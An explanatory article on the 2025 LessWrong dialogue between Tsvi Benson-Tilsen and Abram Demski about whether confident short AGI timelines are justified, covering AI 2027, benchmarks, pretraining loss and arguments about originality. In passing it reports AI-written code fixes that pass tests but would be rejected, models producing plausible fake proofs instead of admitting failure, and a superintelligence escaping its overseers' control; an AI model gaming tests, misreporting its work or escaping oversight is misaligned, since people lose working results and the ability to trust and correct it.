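# "Do confident short timelines make sense?": the 2025 dialogue between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski

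## What were Benson-Tilsen and Demski disagreeing about?

In AI forecasting, a timeline is an estimate of when machines will equal or surpass human intelligence in general, usually expressed as probabilities over future years. People who study the question professionally disagree by decades. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, two researchers at opposite ends of that range, published a long written dialogue called *Do confident short timelines make sense?* on 15 July 2025 on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the argument over the dangers of AI. Demski thought it at least as likely as not that AI far beyond human ability would exist by about 2030. Benson-Tilsen put the chance at around 1% and did not see why Demski was so confident.

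Benson-Tilsen and Demski were discussing large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which are neural networks trained to predict text and then trained further to follow instructions and reason. Both men accepted that these models had improved quickly, but they disagreed about how much that improvement helps predict when much more powerful AI will arrive.

### The participants and what each wanted

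Demski and Benson-Tilsen both come from theoretical AI safety research. Demski works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it is for a system to reason and pursue goals. According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at the research training programme MATS, his best-known work is "Embedded Agency", written with Scott Garrabrant, and his recent research concerns when people can justifiably trust an AI. Benson-Tilsen collaborated on "Logical Induction" and then in June 2017 joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit devoted to the theory of safe AI (Foresight Institute, *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*). He stayed seven years. By the time of his 2025 interview on Doom Debates, a podcast about AI risk (*Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies*), he had co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes human germline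 engineering in the hope that smarter people could work out how to make AI safe.

The two had argued about timelines on and off for years. In 2025 they held a video call in front of a few other people, but Benson-Tilsen botched the recording and lost the beginning and the last third. He came away unsatisfied and told Demski, in effect, to "argue or update". They corresponded by email, then moved to LessWrong and traded replies for weeks, with one gap of several weeks. Each quoted and answered fragments of the other's messages, sometimes before reading to the end. In their closing remarks both complained bitterly about the threading, and Benson-Tilsen said he still could not restate Demski's case in a way Demski would accept.

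Demski was partly examining his own views, which he wrote had depended heavily on whom he had talked to last. His median date for superintelligence was decades away after conversations with Benson-Tilsen or the researcher Sam Eisenstat, but less than ten years away after conversations with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo or with Samuel Buteau. On average, his timelines had become shorter over time. He wanted to find out whether he could defend his current position or would be persuaded to change it again.

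Benson-Tilsen gave a strategic reason at the outset. He thought that people working to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something as final) put too much effort into plans that help only if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within ten years. His *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) gives the fuller argument. Suppose everyone with money or skill believes, correctly, that AGI is coming soon. If each of them backs the few projects that rank highest without checking what the others are doing, a project that would help in thirty years but not in ten gets no funding. People then stop proposing such projects, and funders see no good ones to fund.

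Benson-Tilsen's favoured slow project was enhancing human intelligence. He reasoned that if ordinary humans cannot solve AI safety in time but enhanced humans could, then producing them a year sooner is worth almost as much as delaying AGI by a year. The plan needs time because children take about twenty years to become researchers. Benson-Tilsen therefore had a professional stake in the question of timelines, but a limited one. When a reader of his *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* (2025) asked whether the project presupposes no AGI for two decades, he replied that it requires only not being very confident that AGI will arrive early. Demski's highest figure, 60% by 2030, leaves a 40% chance that AGI arrives later or never, so the complaint about neglected slow projects keeps some force even if Demski was right about the timing. Benson-Tilsen also expected everyone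 to die if AGI came within five years, but noted that this does not make such an early arrival less likely.

### The scenario behind Demski's forecast

Demski largely accepted the picture in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo and four co-authors, including the blogger Scott Alexander and the competitive forecaster Eli Lifland. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its models to do AI research. By early 2026, AI assistants have made its search for better training methods 50% faster. In March 2027 it has a model that codes better and faster than any human, and it runs 200,000 copies. This only quadruples the pace of progress, because coding is one bottleneck among several. The model is still weak in "research taste", the judgement of what to study next, since feedback on such choices is slow and examples are scarce.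 OpenBrain then uses its automated programmers to build training environments that teach the missing skills, and over the course of 2027 its AIs overtake all humans at all tasks. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and a more hopeful one in which the company slows down and humans keep control.

The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) describes Kokotajlo drawing the sequence on a whiteboard for a reporter: superhuman coder (SC), superhuman AI researcher (SAR), superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), then artificial superintelligence (ASI). This order won Demski over. He had worried that language models lagged badly in some areas, but on this account they only have to improve at the skills that speed up AI research, and AI can then do the work of improving the weaker abilities. OpenAI's earlier release of o1, a model trained to reason at length before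 answering, had pushed him the same way by persuading him that the leading companies would change methods when an old one stopped producing gains.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that the scenario's timeline resembled Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, according to notes the authors later added to the web edition of *AI 2027*, 2027 was their single most likely year and their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder alone, the first of the scenario's capability milestones, was 2030. Demski's even odds by 2029 were therefore close to the authors' forecasts at the time, which they have since revised.

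Benson-Tilsen had not read AI 2027. When asked where he disagreed with the scenario, he declined to go through a long piece of fiction without a special reason. He guessed that he would first disagree at the point where the AI starts having ideas novel enough to lead to AGI. This was a fair guess, because OpenBrain's automated researchers do make major algorithmic breakthroughs in the scenario's March 2027. But he did not answer the specific argument about order that had influenced Demski.

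### The probabilities

The two stated many figures, about events that are similar but not identical.

| Who, and when | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen, 2023 essay | AGI in the next 10–15 years | 3–10% |
| Benson-Tilsen, 2023 essay | AGI in the 45 or so years after that | 40–45% (overall median about 2075) |
| Demski, opening of the 2025 dialogue, as Benson-Tilsen reported it | Fast, unbounded, recursively self-improving general intelligence by 2029 | About 50% |
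| Demski, as discussed during the dialogue | AGI by 2030, or "in 5 years" | 60% |
| Benson-Tilsen, during the dialogue | The AI companies' current line of work leads to AGI by 2030 | Above 0.1%, below 4% |
| Demski, end of the dialogue | An intelligence explosion before 2030 | About 30% |
| Benson-Tilsen, comments under the dialogue, 2025 | AGI by the end of 2030 | About 0.5–1% |

Demski's first two figures may not reflect a change of mind, since he could have put ten percentage points on the extra year. The drop to 30% was a real change, and Demski described it as one, after working out how few further changes of training method the fast route allowed for. Given what he had said about his own suggestibility, it is hard to know how much of the drop came from the arguments and how much from spending several weeks with Benson-Tilsen.

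He also gave two conditional estimates. If only the size of training runs changed between July 2025 and July 2030, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2030 at no more than 10%. If AI tools became good enough to search and combine every existing idea about intelligence, and to turn ideas into working code with little effort, he gave a 30% chance that humans could use them to build strongly superhuman AI within a few more years. Unlike the 30% in the table, this estimate depends on a condition and has a looser deadline.

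Benson-Tilsen's numbers are more consistent than they first appear. The 4% figure is an upper limit on the probability of AGI by one route, and 0.5–1% is his estimate for AGI by any route by the end of 2030. Both are compatible with the 3–10% he gave in 2023 for a longer period. He called the 2023 figures "butt-numbers" and was reluctant to give them, partly because published probabilities encourage people to copy one another. He added that a single probability mixes things he had thought about with things he had no idea about, such as how many people will be doing original AI research in fifteen years.

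Benson-Tilsen said he would start a proper model with a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution gives the waiting time until the *k*-th of a series of independent events that arrive at a steady average rate. His essay treats AGI as depending on a number of significant ideas about intelligence, so *k* can naturally be read as the number of ideas still missing. The mixture covers several values of *k* because nobody knows the true one. He would then stretch the result to allow for the unknown number of original researchers.

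With *r* ideas arriving per year on average, the chance of having all *k* within *t* years is

P = 1 − e^(−rt) × [1 + rt + (rt)²/2! + … + (rt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!].

If such ideas came at a made-up rate of one per decade, the chance of reaching AGI within five years would be 39% with one idea missing, 9% with two, and 1.4% with three. Two people who agreed about the pace of discovery could therefore differ almost thirtyfold in their five-year forecasts if one thought one idea was missing and the other thought three were. Benson-Tilsen said he hardly knew how many were missing, only that the number did not look like zero.

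If we ignore the differences in wording and take Benson-Tilsen's probability as 1%, Demski's 60% corresponds to odds about 150 times higher, and his 30% to odds about 42 times higher. Demski conceded a good deal, but the two still disagreed by a very large margin.

### AGI, ASI and LP25

They disagreed partly because they used "AGI" for different things. In the 2023 essay, Benson-Tilsen had defined it as a machine that has large effects on the world in the same way people do, by working out how to work things out, applying that ability very widely, and using the results to build powerful artefacts. He wrote that a system could also threaten human survival without being AGI, such as a fairly narrow program that found a way to manufacture objects atom by atom.

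Demski used "AGI" for the language models of 2025, in contrast with narrow AI such as chess engines, programs that look for particular things in X-rays, and the software that matches Uber drivers to passengers. He argued that if you lined up every AI system ever made from narrow to general, an enormous gap would separate language models from all the others. He used "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for the later, dangerous systems that could do almost everything better than humans.

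Benson-Tilsen called Demski's use of "AGI" for current systems "very very stupid", since half of their argument was about whether those systems are generally intelligent at all, and the label assumed that they are. Benson-Tilsen proposed "LP25", for the learning programs of 2025. Demski adopted it with little fuss and kept "ASI" for the future systems. When he answered Benson-Tilsen's arguments about general intelligence, he substituted "ASI", remarking that the translation was not totally safe. The substitution probably does little harm to the forecasts, because Benson-Tilsen thought that a truly general AI would be superintelligent already or very soon. It matters more to how the evidence is read. Demski's usage makes a 2025 model an early version of general AI, so that progress means improving it, while on Benson-Tilsen's usage the model may not be a version of general AI at all.

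The word "confident" caused similar trouble. In the dialogue, Benson-Tilsen said he would have disagreed with a 15% chance by 2030 but would not have found it so strange. He was more careful in the comments, where he said that 10% would not by itself give them much to discuss, but that from about 25% he would expect them to be able to find a disagreement by asking about the reasons for their figures. He did not claim the line was sharp. On reflection, he suspected that even 10% by 2030 would lead to bad strategy if it implied something like 20% by 2035, which is at least double the chance he had given in his own essay for roughly that period.

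Cole Wyeth, a commenter who also doubted short timelines, reserved "high confidence" for probabilities above 75%. Demski pointed out that none of his own figures were that high, and asked whether Wyeth was arguing against him. Wyeth replied that 60% by 2030 was still too high. Demski thought a probability is overconfident only relative to some baseline, so even 1% is high to someone who thinks the right answer is 0.001%.

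On this point Benson-Tilsen's usage is more defensible. A 60% probability that an unprecedented invention will arrive in a particular five-year window is a strong claim that needs evidence favouring that window, even though 60% would be a modest degree of belief about a question with two outcomes and no other information. Demski seems at times to have used even odds to express doubt. He recalled that in 2016 he had given 50% to the idea that deep learning (training many-layered neural networks) could be the right approach to AGI, and explained that he had been unable to decide "beyond a coinflip".

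### What they agreed on

Their disagreement about timelines made no difference to what they wanted done about AGI research. Benson-Tilsen wanted AGI banned. He thought the chance that the companies' current work would kill everyone was small but obviously above 0.1%, and that it was atrocious to run even that small a risk. The dialogue ends, under Demski's final remarks, with a call to stop all AGI research. Wyeth, who didn't fully agree with either of them about timelines, also wanted a pause.

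They also agreed on much of what 2025 models could not do. Demski accepted that the models did poorly on novel and creative tasks, that they needed far more data than people do to learn the same thing, and that a human with the same knowledge could do much that they could not. He gave an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. A language model worked well as an interactive textbook, and he found no flaw in its explanations, but it made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the same ideas in a slightly unfamiliar way. He had not yet tried this with the newer reasoning models. He thought they might do significantly better, but was a little pessimistic because, in his experience, they still produced faulty proofs of new theorems.

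## Does past progress show that superintelligence is near?

Both men accepted that the models of 2025 did badly on novel tasks, so Demski needed a reason to expect that weakness to disappear within about five years. The natural place to look is the record of AI progress. Benson-Tilsen began the dialogue by writing out the argument he thought confident forecasters were drawing from that record:

1. AI systems now perform many tasks that they could not perform before.
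2. They may still do much worse on tasks that are truly novel or creative.
3. Current research will very soon produce systems that succeed on novel tasks too, because the progress in step 1 will continue.

Benson-Tilsen called this an enthymeme, an argument that leaves out a premise. A run of successes on familiar tasks is a reason to expect more successes on familiar tasks, but expecting success on novel tasks requires a further premise. He suggested three candidates for it. Perhaps the tasks AI can do have been getting steadily more novel, and this will continue. Perhaps uncreative AI will help human researchers invent creative AI within a couple of years. Or perhaps step 2 is false and models are already fully creative.

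Demski rejected the claim that models were already fully creative and defended the other two. The usefulness of uncreative AI to researchers bears on the speed of research. The value of past progress as evidence depends on whether success spreads from familiar tasks to novel ones. Benson-Tilsen asked, "WHAT JUSTIFIES THIS INDUCTION??" and ruled out "obviously" as an answer.

### The school-grade ladder

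Demski had said early in their discussions that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. He supported this by comparing successive models to students at higher and higher levels. GPT-1 (June 2018) wrote roughly like an elementary-school pupil, GPT-2 (February 2019) like a middle-school pupil and GPT-3 (June 2020) like a high-school student. GPT-4 (March 2023) was roughly at undergraduate level and Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) at graduate level, both in every subject at once. If AI keeps improving at a similar pace, it will soon pass the best humans in every field.

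Demski himself noted that GPT-4 did very well on the math section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, but still made elementary-school mistakes in arithmetic. The four steps took 8, 16, 33 and 12 months, so the pace is also less regular than the word "ladder" suggests. The grades are loose too. Later in the dialogue, Demski discussed a graph on which GPT-4 is only a "smart high schooler". He did not know how its labels were placed, but he found the projection roughly sensible. He expected the AI of 2027 to resemble a smart PhD student about as well as GPT-4 had resembled a smart high-school student.

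Benson-Tilsen thought this was "utterly wrong". The comparison holds in some respects and fails in others, and he thought the failures were important signs of what the systems lacked. Demski agreed that the failures existed and were important. This concedes more than he made it sound, because if the grades fit models badly on the abilities in dispute, extending the grades into the future does not show when models will gain those abilities.

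Benson-Tilsen's first, simpler objection to the ladder was that language models learn from data that humans produced, so progress could easily stop somewhere within the human range without that being a coincidence. Demski accepted this and wrote that it invalidated the argument, at least in that form.

### Raising the ceiling

He replaced it with an argument about training methods, each of which has a different upper limit.

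A model that only imitates text can at best do what humans can produce a lot of data for. Companies then added reinforcement learning from human feedback, which became famous with ChatGPT in November 2022. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. This raises the limit, because people can recognise better answers than they can write. In practice the limit is lower than what people can recognise, because the second model learns human judgement imperfectly and the raters often work in a hurry.

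The release of o1 in September 2024 brought reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model tries problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics exercises with known solutions, and reasons at length before answering. Training then makes the model more likely to reason in the ways that led to correct answers. This method can improve performance only as far as people can test it, and Demski pointed out that we can test performance far above the human level. This was the second change of method in four years, and he expected more.

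This is a good answer to the objection about human data, but it does not supply the missing premise, because a ceiling on performance doesn't show how far performance will rise. Training on checkable problems directly improves performance on checkable problems, and Demski relied on "some amount of generalization" to extend the improvement to other problems. Benson-Tilsen was asking how much generalisation there will be.

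Later measurements suggest that the gains do carry over, but unevenly. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared four measures of progress around the time reasoning models arrived and found that all but one sped up. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, on which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Scores on it kept rising at the same linear rate as before. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that sort of setup. If so, models kept improving on an unfamiliar setup, but no faster than before.

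An AI system can also pass a test without doing the job. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems with automatic tests. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in its *Notes* that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the recent AI-written fixes that passed those tests.

Demski suggested that models with so much knowledge failed on unfamiliar problems because companies train them to give people what they ask for. A model asked to prove a theorem therefore produces something that looks like a proof instead of reporting that it can't find one. On this view, the model has a good grasp of valid reasoning but the wrong incentives, and better training would bring out abilities it already has. He allowed that the problem might go deeper, and that models might handle cases similar to their training data well but new kinds of cases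 very badly.

### Everything that follows from what we know

TJ, who attended the video call, suggested that language models might compute the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning every conclusion that follows from combining things people already know. Demski thought current models could not do this but improved ones might, and that such a model would beat all human experts at answering questions and would already be quite dangerous.

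Demski then proposed a higher limit, the "inductive closure." In an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, a model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function could sometimes write out the function's code. It had inferred a general rule that its training data never stated. The inductive closure adds every inference of this kind to the deductive closure, deduces everything that follows from the enlarged set, and repeats both steps.

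A commenter objected that the deductive closure is far too powerful. The closure of the axioms of set theory contains a proof of every provable mathematical statement, and the commenter doubted that even a superintelligence could reach it. In one sense, a simple program can already do this given unlimited time, by trying all possible proofs in order. Demski conceded that he should have limited the computation.

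The concession matters because a system with a realistic limit on computation can't explore every chain of valid inferences. Suppose it can choose among ten inferences at every step. There are then 10³⁰ possible chains of thirty steps, and almost all of them lead nowhere interesting. What the system can reach depends on how well it guesses which chains are worth following, and guessing well is a large part of what people mean by creativity in mathematics. So the bounded closure might be very large or rather small, depending on this ability, which was already in dispute.

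### What does a rising score tell us?

Benson-Tilsen's most general reply was that people had drawn only one of two conclusions they should draw from language models. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he argued that we rightly conclude from the models' impressive behaviour that we have invented something surprisingly general, but should also conclude that this behaviour needs less general intelligence than we thought. He called the second conclusion the "missing update".

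The argument from past progress rests on what Benson-Tilsen called a broken inference. When a person talks sensibly about category theory, we can infer that they have a feel for the mathematical objects. They can recognise the same structure in a new setting, or change the definition and sense what would still be true. We can infer this because people rarely learn to produce the sentences without the understanding. He argued that the inference fails for language models because their training favours tasks that are short, easy to score and rich in examples. Some of the best signs of understanding take a long time to appear, are hard to score and leave few examples.

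Demski agreed with "something like this". He too had expected fluent conversation to come with more real understanding, and he was surprised that it didn't. But he thought the understanding might still come later, since early aeroplanes and cars were also poor versions of what followed. He assumed this in his shorter timeline and gave the missing update more weight in his longer one.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why more good benchmark scores do little to settle whether superintelligence is near. Suppose current methods are either near general intelligence, far from it but still improving on benchmarks, or about to stall. Suppose also that the chance of a substantial rise in benchmark scores next year is 95% if they are near, 90% if they are far and 10% if they are about to stall. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the chance of what happened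 under that hypothesis, then rescales the products to add up to 100%.

| Hypothesis | At the start | After one rise | After two rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 20% | 25% | 27% |
| Far, but still improving | 60% | 72% | 73% |
| About to stall | 20% | 3% | 0.3% |

The first rise in scores is informative because it nearly rules out the stall. Further rises barely change the balance between "near" and "far", since both hypotheses predicted them. Benson-Tilsen made this point with a sketch and said he wasn't sure of his reasoning, but it is sound. A result that is more likely under one hypothesis than the other would change the balance much more. If current methods have a 60% chance of passing some test of novel work when they are near and a 10% chance when they are far, passing it would raise the probability of "near" from 27% to 69%.

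The calculation depends on "far" really predicting the rise, and a sceptic who accepts each new achievement only in retrospect cannot justify that 90%. Demski worried about this because it is easy to keep redefining creativity as whatever AI cannot do yet. He compared it to the "god of the gaps", the habit of locating God in whatever science cannot yet explain.

### Horses, dams and the supply of text

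Benson-Tilsen compared the trend in AI progress to the number of horses pulling a carriage. If that number has doubled from one to two to four to eight, it doesn't follow that a horse-drawn carriage will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become enormously more powerful, but only because people invented several other technologies. Similarly, the output of AI research can keep rising even though every particular set of ideas runs out.

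Demski accepted most of this but thought that the choice of technique had mattered little in AI's history. He thought genetic algorithms, which improve programs by mutation and selection, do about as well as deep learning when they get similar effort and computing power. He offered no evidence for this. His better defence was that his forecast didn't depend on existing techniques alone, because he expected the companies to keep inventing new ones.

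The later record fits the picture of successive inventions fairly well. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's rate of progress on the index roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company's scores otherwise rose at a fairly steady rate. nostalgebraist suspected that both companies had gained from the same invention at different times. If so, how long the current trend holds depends on whether and when there is another invention.

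Demski compared AI progress to water rising behind a dam. The level had long been growing exponentially, but it used to be under an inch and now it was several feet. He thought it would be strange to dismiss someone who worried about an overflow merely because the growth had always been exponential. He admitted that he and Benson-Tilsen disagreed about how to measure the water. Benson-Tilsen replied that someone had recently opened another dam upstream all the way. In his view, the rapid rise came from distilling a huge stock of human data, and that dam could not open any further. Other tributaries had dams too, but he did not know how many would have to open to cause a flood.

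Demski answered that the water from the first dam was still arriving, and that this water would break a second dam by letting AI collect and apply human researchers' existing ideas. The first claim became partly testable in November 2026, when OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss.

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, you look up the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average:

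L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token *i*, given the tokens before it).

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss (lower is better) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. At those losses, the typical probability a model gives the right token is 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's record of its models' pretraining loss, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. They estimated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The improvement from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate.

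This counts against Benson-Tilsen's claim that the gate was already fully open, which he made in mid-2025, near the end of a long flat stretch in pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later stages of training. The flat stretch is also a problem for Benson-Tilsen because capabilities kept rising while the measured benefit from distilling text did not. In the clearest example, from Lorica (2026), *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Among models with downloadable weights, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated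 that capabilities at a fixed loss still rose about half as fast as the overall frontier. Progress therefore had a second source, though not the one Demski described.

Extending the steep new line very far would be a mistake. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then gained two years of ordinary research progress at once. That would produce the same bend without lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the bend is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, and notes that OpenAI had little held-out data to test on.

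It is also unclear how much text is left to exploit. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Much of the improvement came from gathering more of the internet and filtering it well, which cannot go on forever unless AI-generated text can take over, a possibility they did not test.

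The loss figures barely measure progress on novel tasks. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict data, and the fall in loss did accompany major new abilities. But an average over all tokens can hide changes in the few that matter most. Suppose, again for illustration, that one token in a thousand requires a new idea, and a model's loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 3. The average falls by only 0.002, less than a tenth of a year's progress at the old, slow rate, so a great improvement at new ideas might not be visible in the curve. The curve could also fall a long way without any such improvement.

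### Whack-a-mole

Mateusz Bagiński, who attended the video call, doubted that researchers could fix language models' failures on novel tasks one at a time. He compared this to debates about AI safety in which an optimist offers a specific remedy for each proposed danger, and the pessimist finally replies that a danger nobody has named will kill us, so we need a systematic solution. Bagiński said that Demski was playing the same game of whack-a-mole with the models' shortcomings, and should expect unnamed ones to keep appearing.

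Demski replied that safety researchers who miss one problem may not get a second attempt, because a superintelligence could escape their control. Capability researchers can try again when a system fails, so their work is "whack-a-mole with infinite retries". He argued that they don't need a general theory of intelligence if they can keep fixing problems until none are left.

In the comments Bagiński explained that retries were not his point. He suspected that a "latent generator", some common cause, produced the failures, and that patching any practical number of them would leave it in place. With unlimited time, patching might eventually remove the cause, but the forecast under discussion was at least 60% by 2030. This is a fair objection to "infinite retries", since a deadline limits the number of retries. Demski answered that each success produces better AI, which helps with the next problem,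 and that studying many small failures is a reasonable way to discover their common cause. Bagiński still thought it rather unlikely that the process would finish soon.

Results on the ARC-AGI tests offer some support to both Demski and Benson-Tilsen. The tests consist of puzzles that are manageable for people but were originally very hard for language models, and Demski had named them as the kind of benchmark researchers would use to find and repair weaknesses. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. Eighteen months later, in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

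These scores also count against Benson-Tilsen's 2023 claim that trained language models would fail to use new analogies that are well within human reach, since finding an unfamiliar rule from a few examples is at least close to using a new analogy. But his case did not depend on such tests. When Demski asked for an analogy benchmark, perhaps one like ARC-AGI, Benson-Tilsen objected that benchmarks favour short tasks with clear feedback and a repeated format, and so miss much of what he meant by general intelligence. ARC-AGI-2 has all of those features. A high score shows that a model can go beyond recall and find new rules within a known kind of puzzle, but this is much less than deciding what to investigate over several years.

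Unlike earlier versions, ARC-AGI-3 puts the player in interactive environments and makes them work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% in the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The adapted result fairly measures what people can get the model to do once they know what it will face. The standard result is a better guide to performance on novel tasks, because nobody can adapt the setup to a problem they haven't anticipated.

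Models that had improved enormously on older reasoning tests scored almost nothing at launch on a new one that people could solve. Bagiński could cite this as the result we would expect if a common cause of their failures remained. Demski could respond by citing the progress over the next eight months. If researchers can overcome each new obstacle that quickly, a common cause may not delay them much, at least where they can build a test. The two explanations differ most in their predictions for a model's first attempt at the next unfamiliar test, before anyone has trained or adapted anything for it. If success spreads to novel tasks, those first scores should rise from one new test to the next.

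## Do language models lack something that general intelligence needs?

Bagiński suspected that language models' failures on novel tasks had a common cause, and Benson-Tilsen suggested one. He thought that a strong mind depends on many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an enormously long and rich search, and that AI researchers have only a few unimpressive ones. In the dialogue, he set out this argument in five steps and asked which steps Demski rejected.

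| Benson-Tilsen's step | Demski's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas. | Agreed, but the two probably differ about how hard the ideas are. |
| 2. Silicon doesn't contain these ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge. So, before we look at the evidence, general intelligence is probably far off. | Agreed about silicon, but bridges become much likelier when people are trying to build them. The conclusion doesn't follow. |
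| 3. No strong body of evidence shows that we have all or most of the ideas. | He can talk to his computer as he would to a person. That is strong evidence unless the missing update explains it away. |
| 4. So we are fairly uninformed about the date, with some lean towards earlier ones. | None given. |
| 5. An uninformed forecast is spread over many years, which makes it a long one. | None given. |

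Demski thought the reasoning in step 2 would also have proved that bridges were a long way off. A commenter accepted this, since at most times before bridges existed, they were in fact a long way off. Demski replied that someone who knows only that steel doesn't assemble itself should be astonished by nearly everything in the modern world. Before forecasting AI, that person has to learn that the planet has intelligent life, centuries of industry and decades of computing. He worried that a sceptic could leave such facts out of both the starting estimate and the evidence used to update it.

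Benson-Tilsen said his point also applied to builders, because people who have steel beams but know nothing about loads can't build a bridge. Demski then compared one way superintelligence might still arrive soon to an architect throwing so much steel into a river that the heap rises above the water and you can technically drive across it. Benson-Tilsen answered that the heap would collapse under the first truck.

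Demski was right that step 2 adds little to the argument, since any sensible forecast made in 2025 starts from the fact that a huge industry is trying to build general intelligence. But Benson-Tilsen made a better point in his closing remarks, using the analogy of building the first bridge. The builders' efforts make a bridge more likely, but to predict that they will finish within a few years, you need to know what the first bridge requires, and you would want to have seen its core elements work.

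### What does an uninformed forecast look like?

Steps 4 and 5, which are supposed to lead from ignorance to a long timeline, give very different numbers depending on how we represent the ignorance. All the figures below are illustrations, calculated as of mid-2025.

| Way of being uninformed | Chance of arrival within five years |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the next 100 years | 5% |
| Spread evenly in the logarithm of the waiting time, from 1 to 100 years | 35% |
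| Laplace's rule, counting from the founding of AI as a field in 1956 | 7% |
| Laplace's rule, counting from GPT-1 in 2018 | 38% |

The logarithmic forecast gives the same probability to a wait of one to ten years as to one of ten to a hundred, so the first five years get ln 5 / ln 100, or 35%. Laplace's rule assumes that the chance of success is the same every year and that we know nothing about its size. After *n* years of failure, it gives a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) that success comes within the next *m* years. The result depends almost entirely on the starting date. Someone who thinks language models began a new enterprise will count from 2018, while someone who thinks they continue an older one will count from 1956.

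None of these forecasts is as low as Benson-Tilsen's 1% or as high as Demski's 60%. Ignorance alone doesn't justify either number, so each man must have relied on something he thought he knew. Benson-Tilsen needed to believe that several ideas were missing and that such ideas come slowly. He believed both, and wrote that most people never have such an idea and that a lucky person has one. The argument therefore depends on step 3 and on exactly what the models of 2025 were missing.

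### The child and the chair

Benson-Tilsen thought that language models lack the ability to gain ideas in what he called an originary way, meaning that the ideas arise in your own mind rather than, for example, being copied. His example was a small child learning about chairs. The child works out largely on its own that some things are for sitting on, and later attaches the word "chair" to the concept it already has. He thought that image generators lack this ability too, and that it is what we are asking about when we ask whether we are getting AGI.

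One reader objected that society might have to raise a billion people to get the one scientist who noticeably advances a given field, so it is odd to hold AI to that standard. Benson-Tilsen replied that practically every child has the ability he meant. An originary idea need not be new to the world, and children rarely extend human knowledge only because earlier people have already found the easy ideas.

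The distinction is clear in principle but very hard to test. If a model has read millions of sentences about chairs, we can't tell whether it would have come up with chairs unaided. Benson-Tilsen mentioned a test that avoids this problem, in which a system would have to find Cantor's diagonal argument (the classic proof that there are more real numbers than whole numbers) from scratch. Ordinary models have read nearly everything, so we can be sure that an idea of theirs is originary only if it is also new. Although every toddler meets his definition, the practical test is therefore close to the one the reader complained about.

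Benson-Tilsen gave two reasons why training wouldn't produce the ability. The first is that people don't write down how they discover things. A few mathematicians, such as Pólya and Hadamard, have tried to describe their thinking, but nearly all published mathematics omits the false starts and the half-formed combinations of ideas that the author dropped after a second. The training data therefore contains "leaps" without the steps in between. Demski granted that text reveals little of the mind's inner workings, and that making models larger wouldn't by itself turn them into simulations of the writers' brains. He still expected "more of the same" to be enough, because he thought a model that kept getting better at proving theorems would at some point have to start inventing abstractions as it reasoned, to understand the problem.

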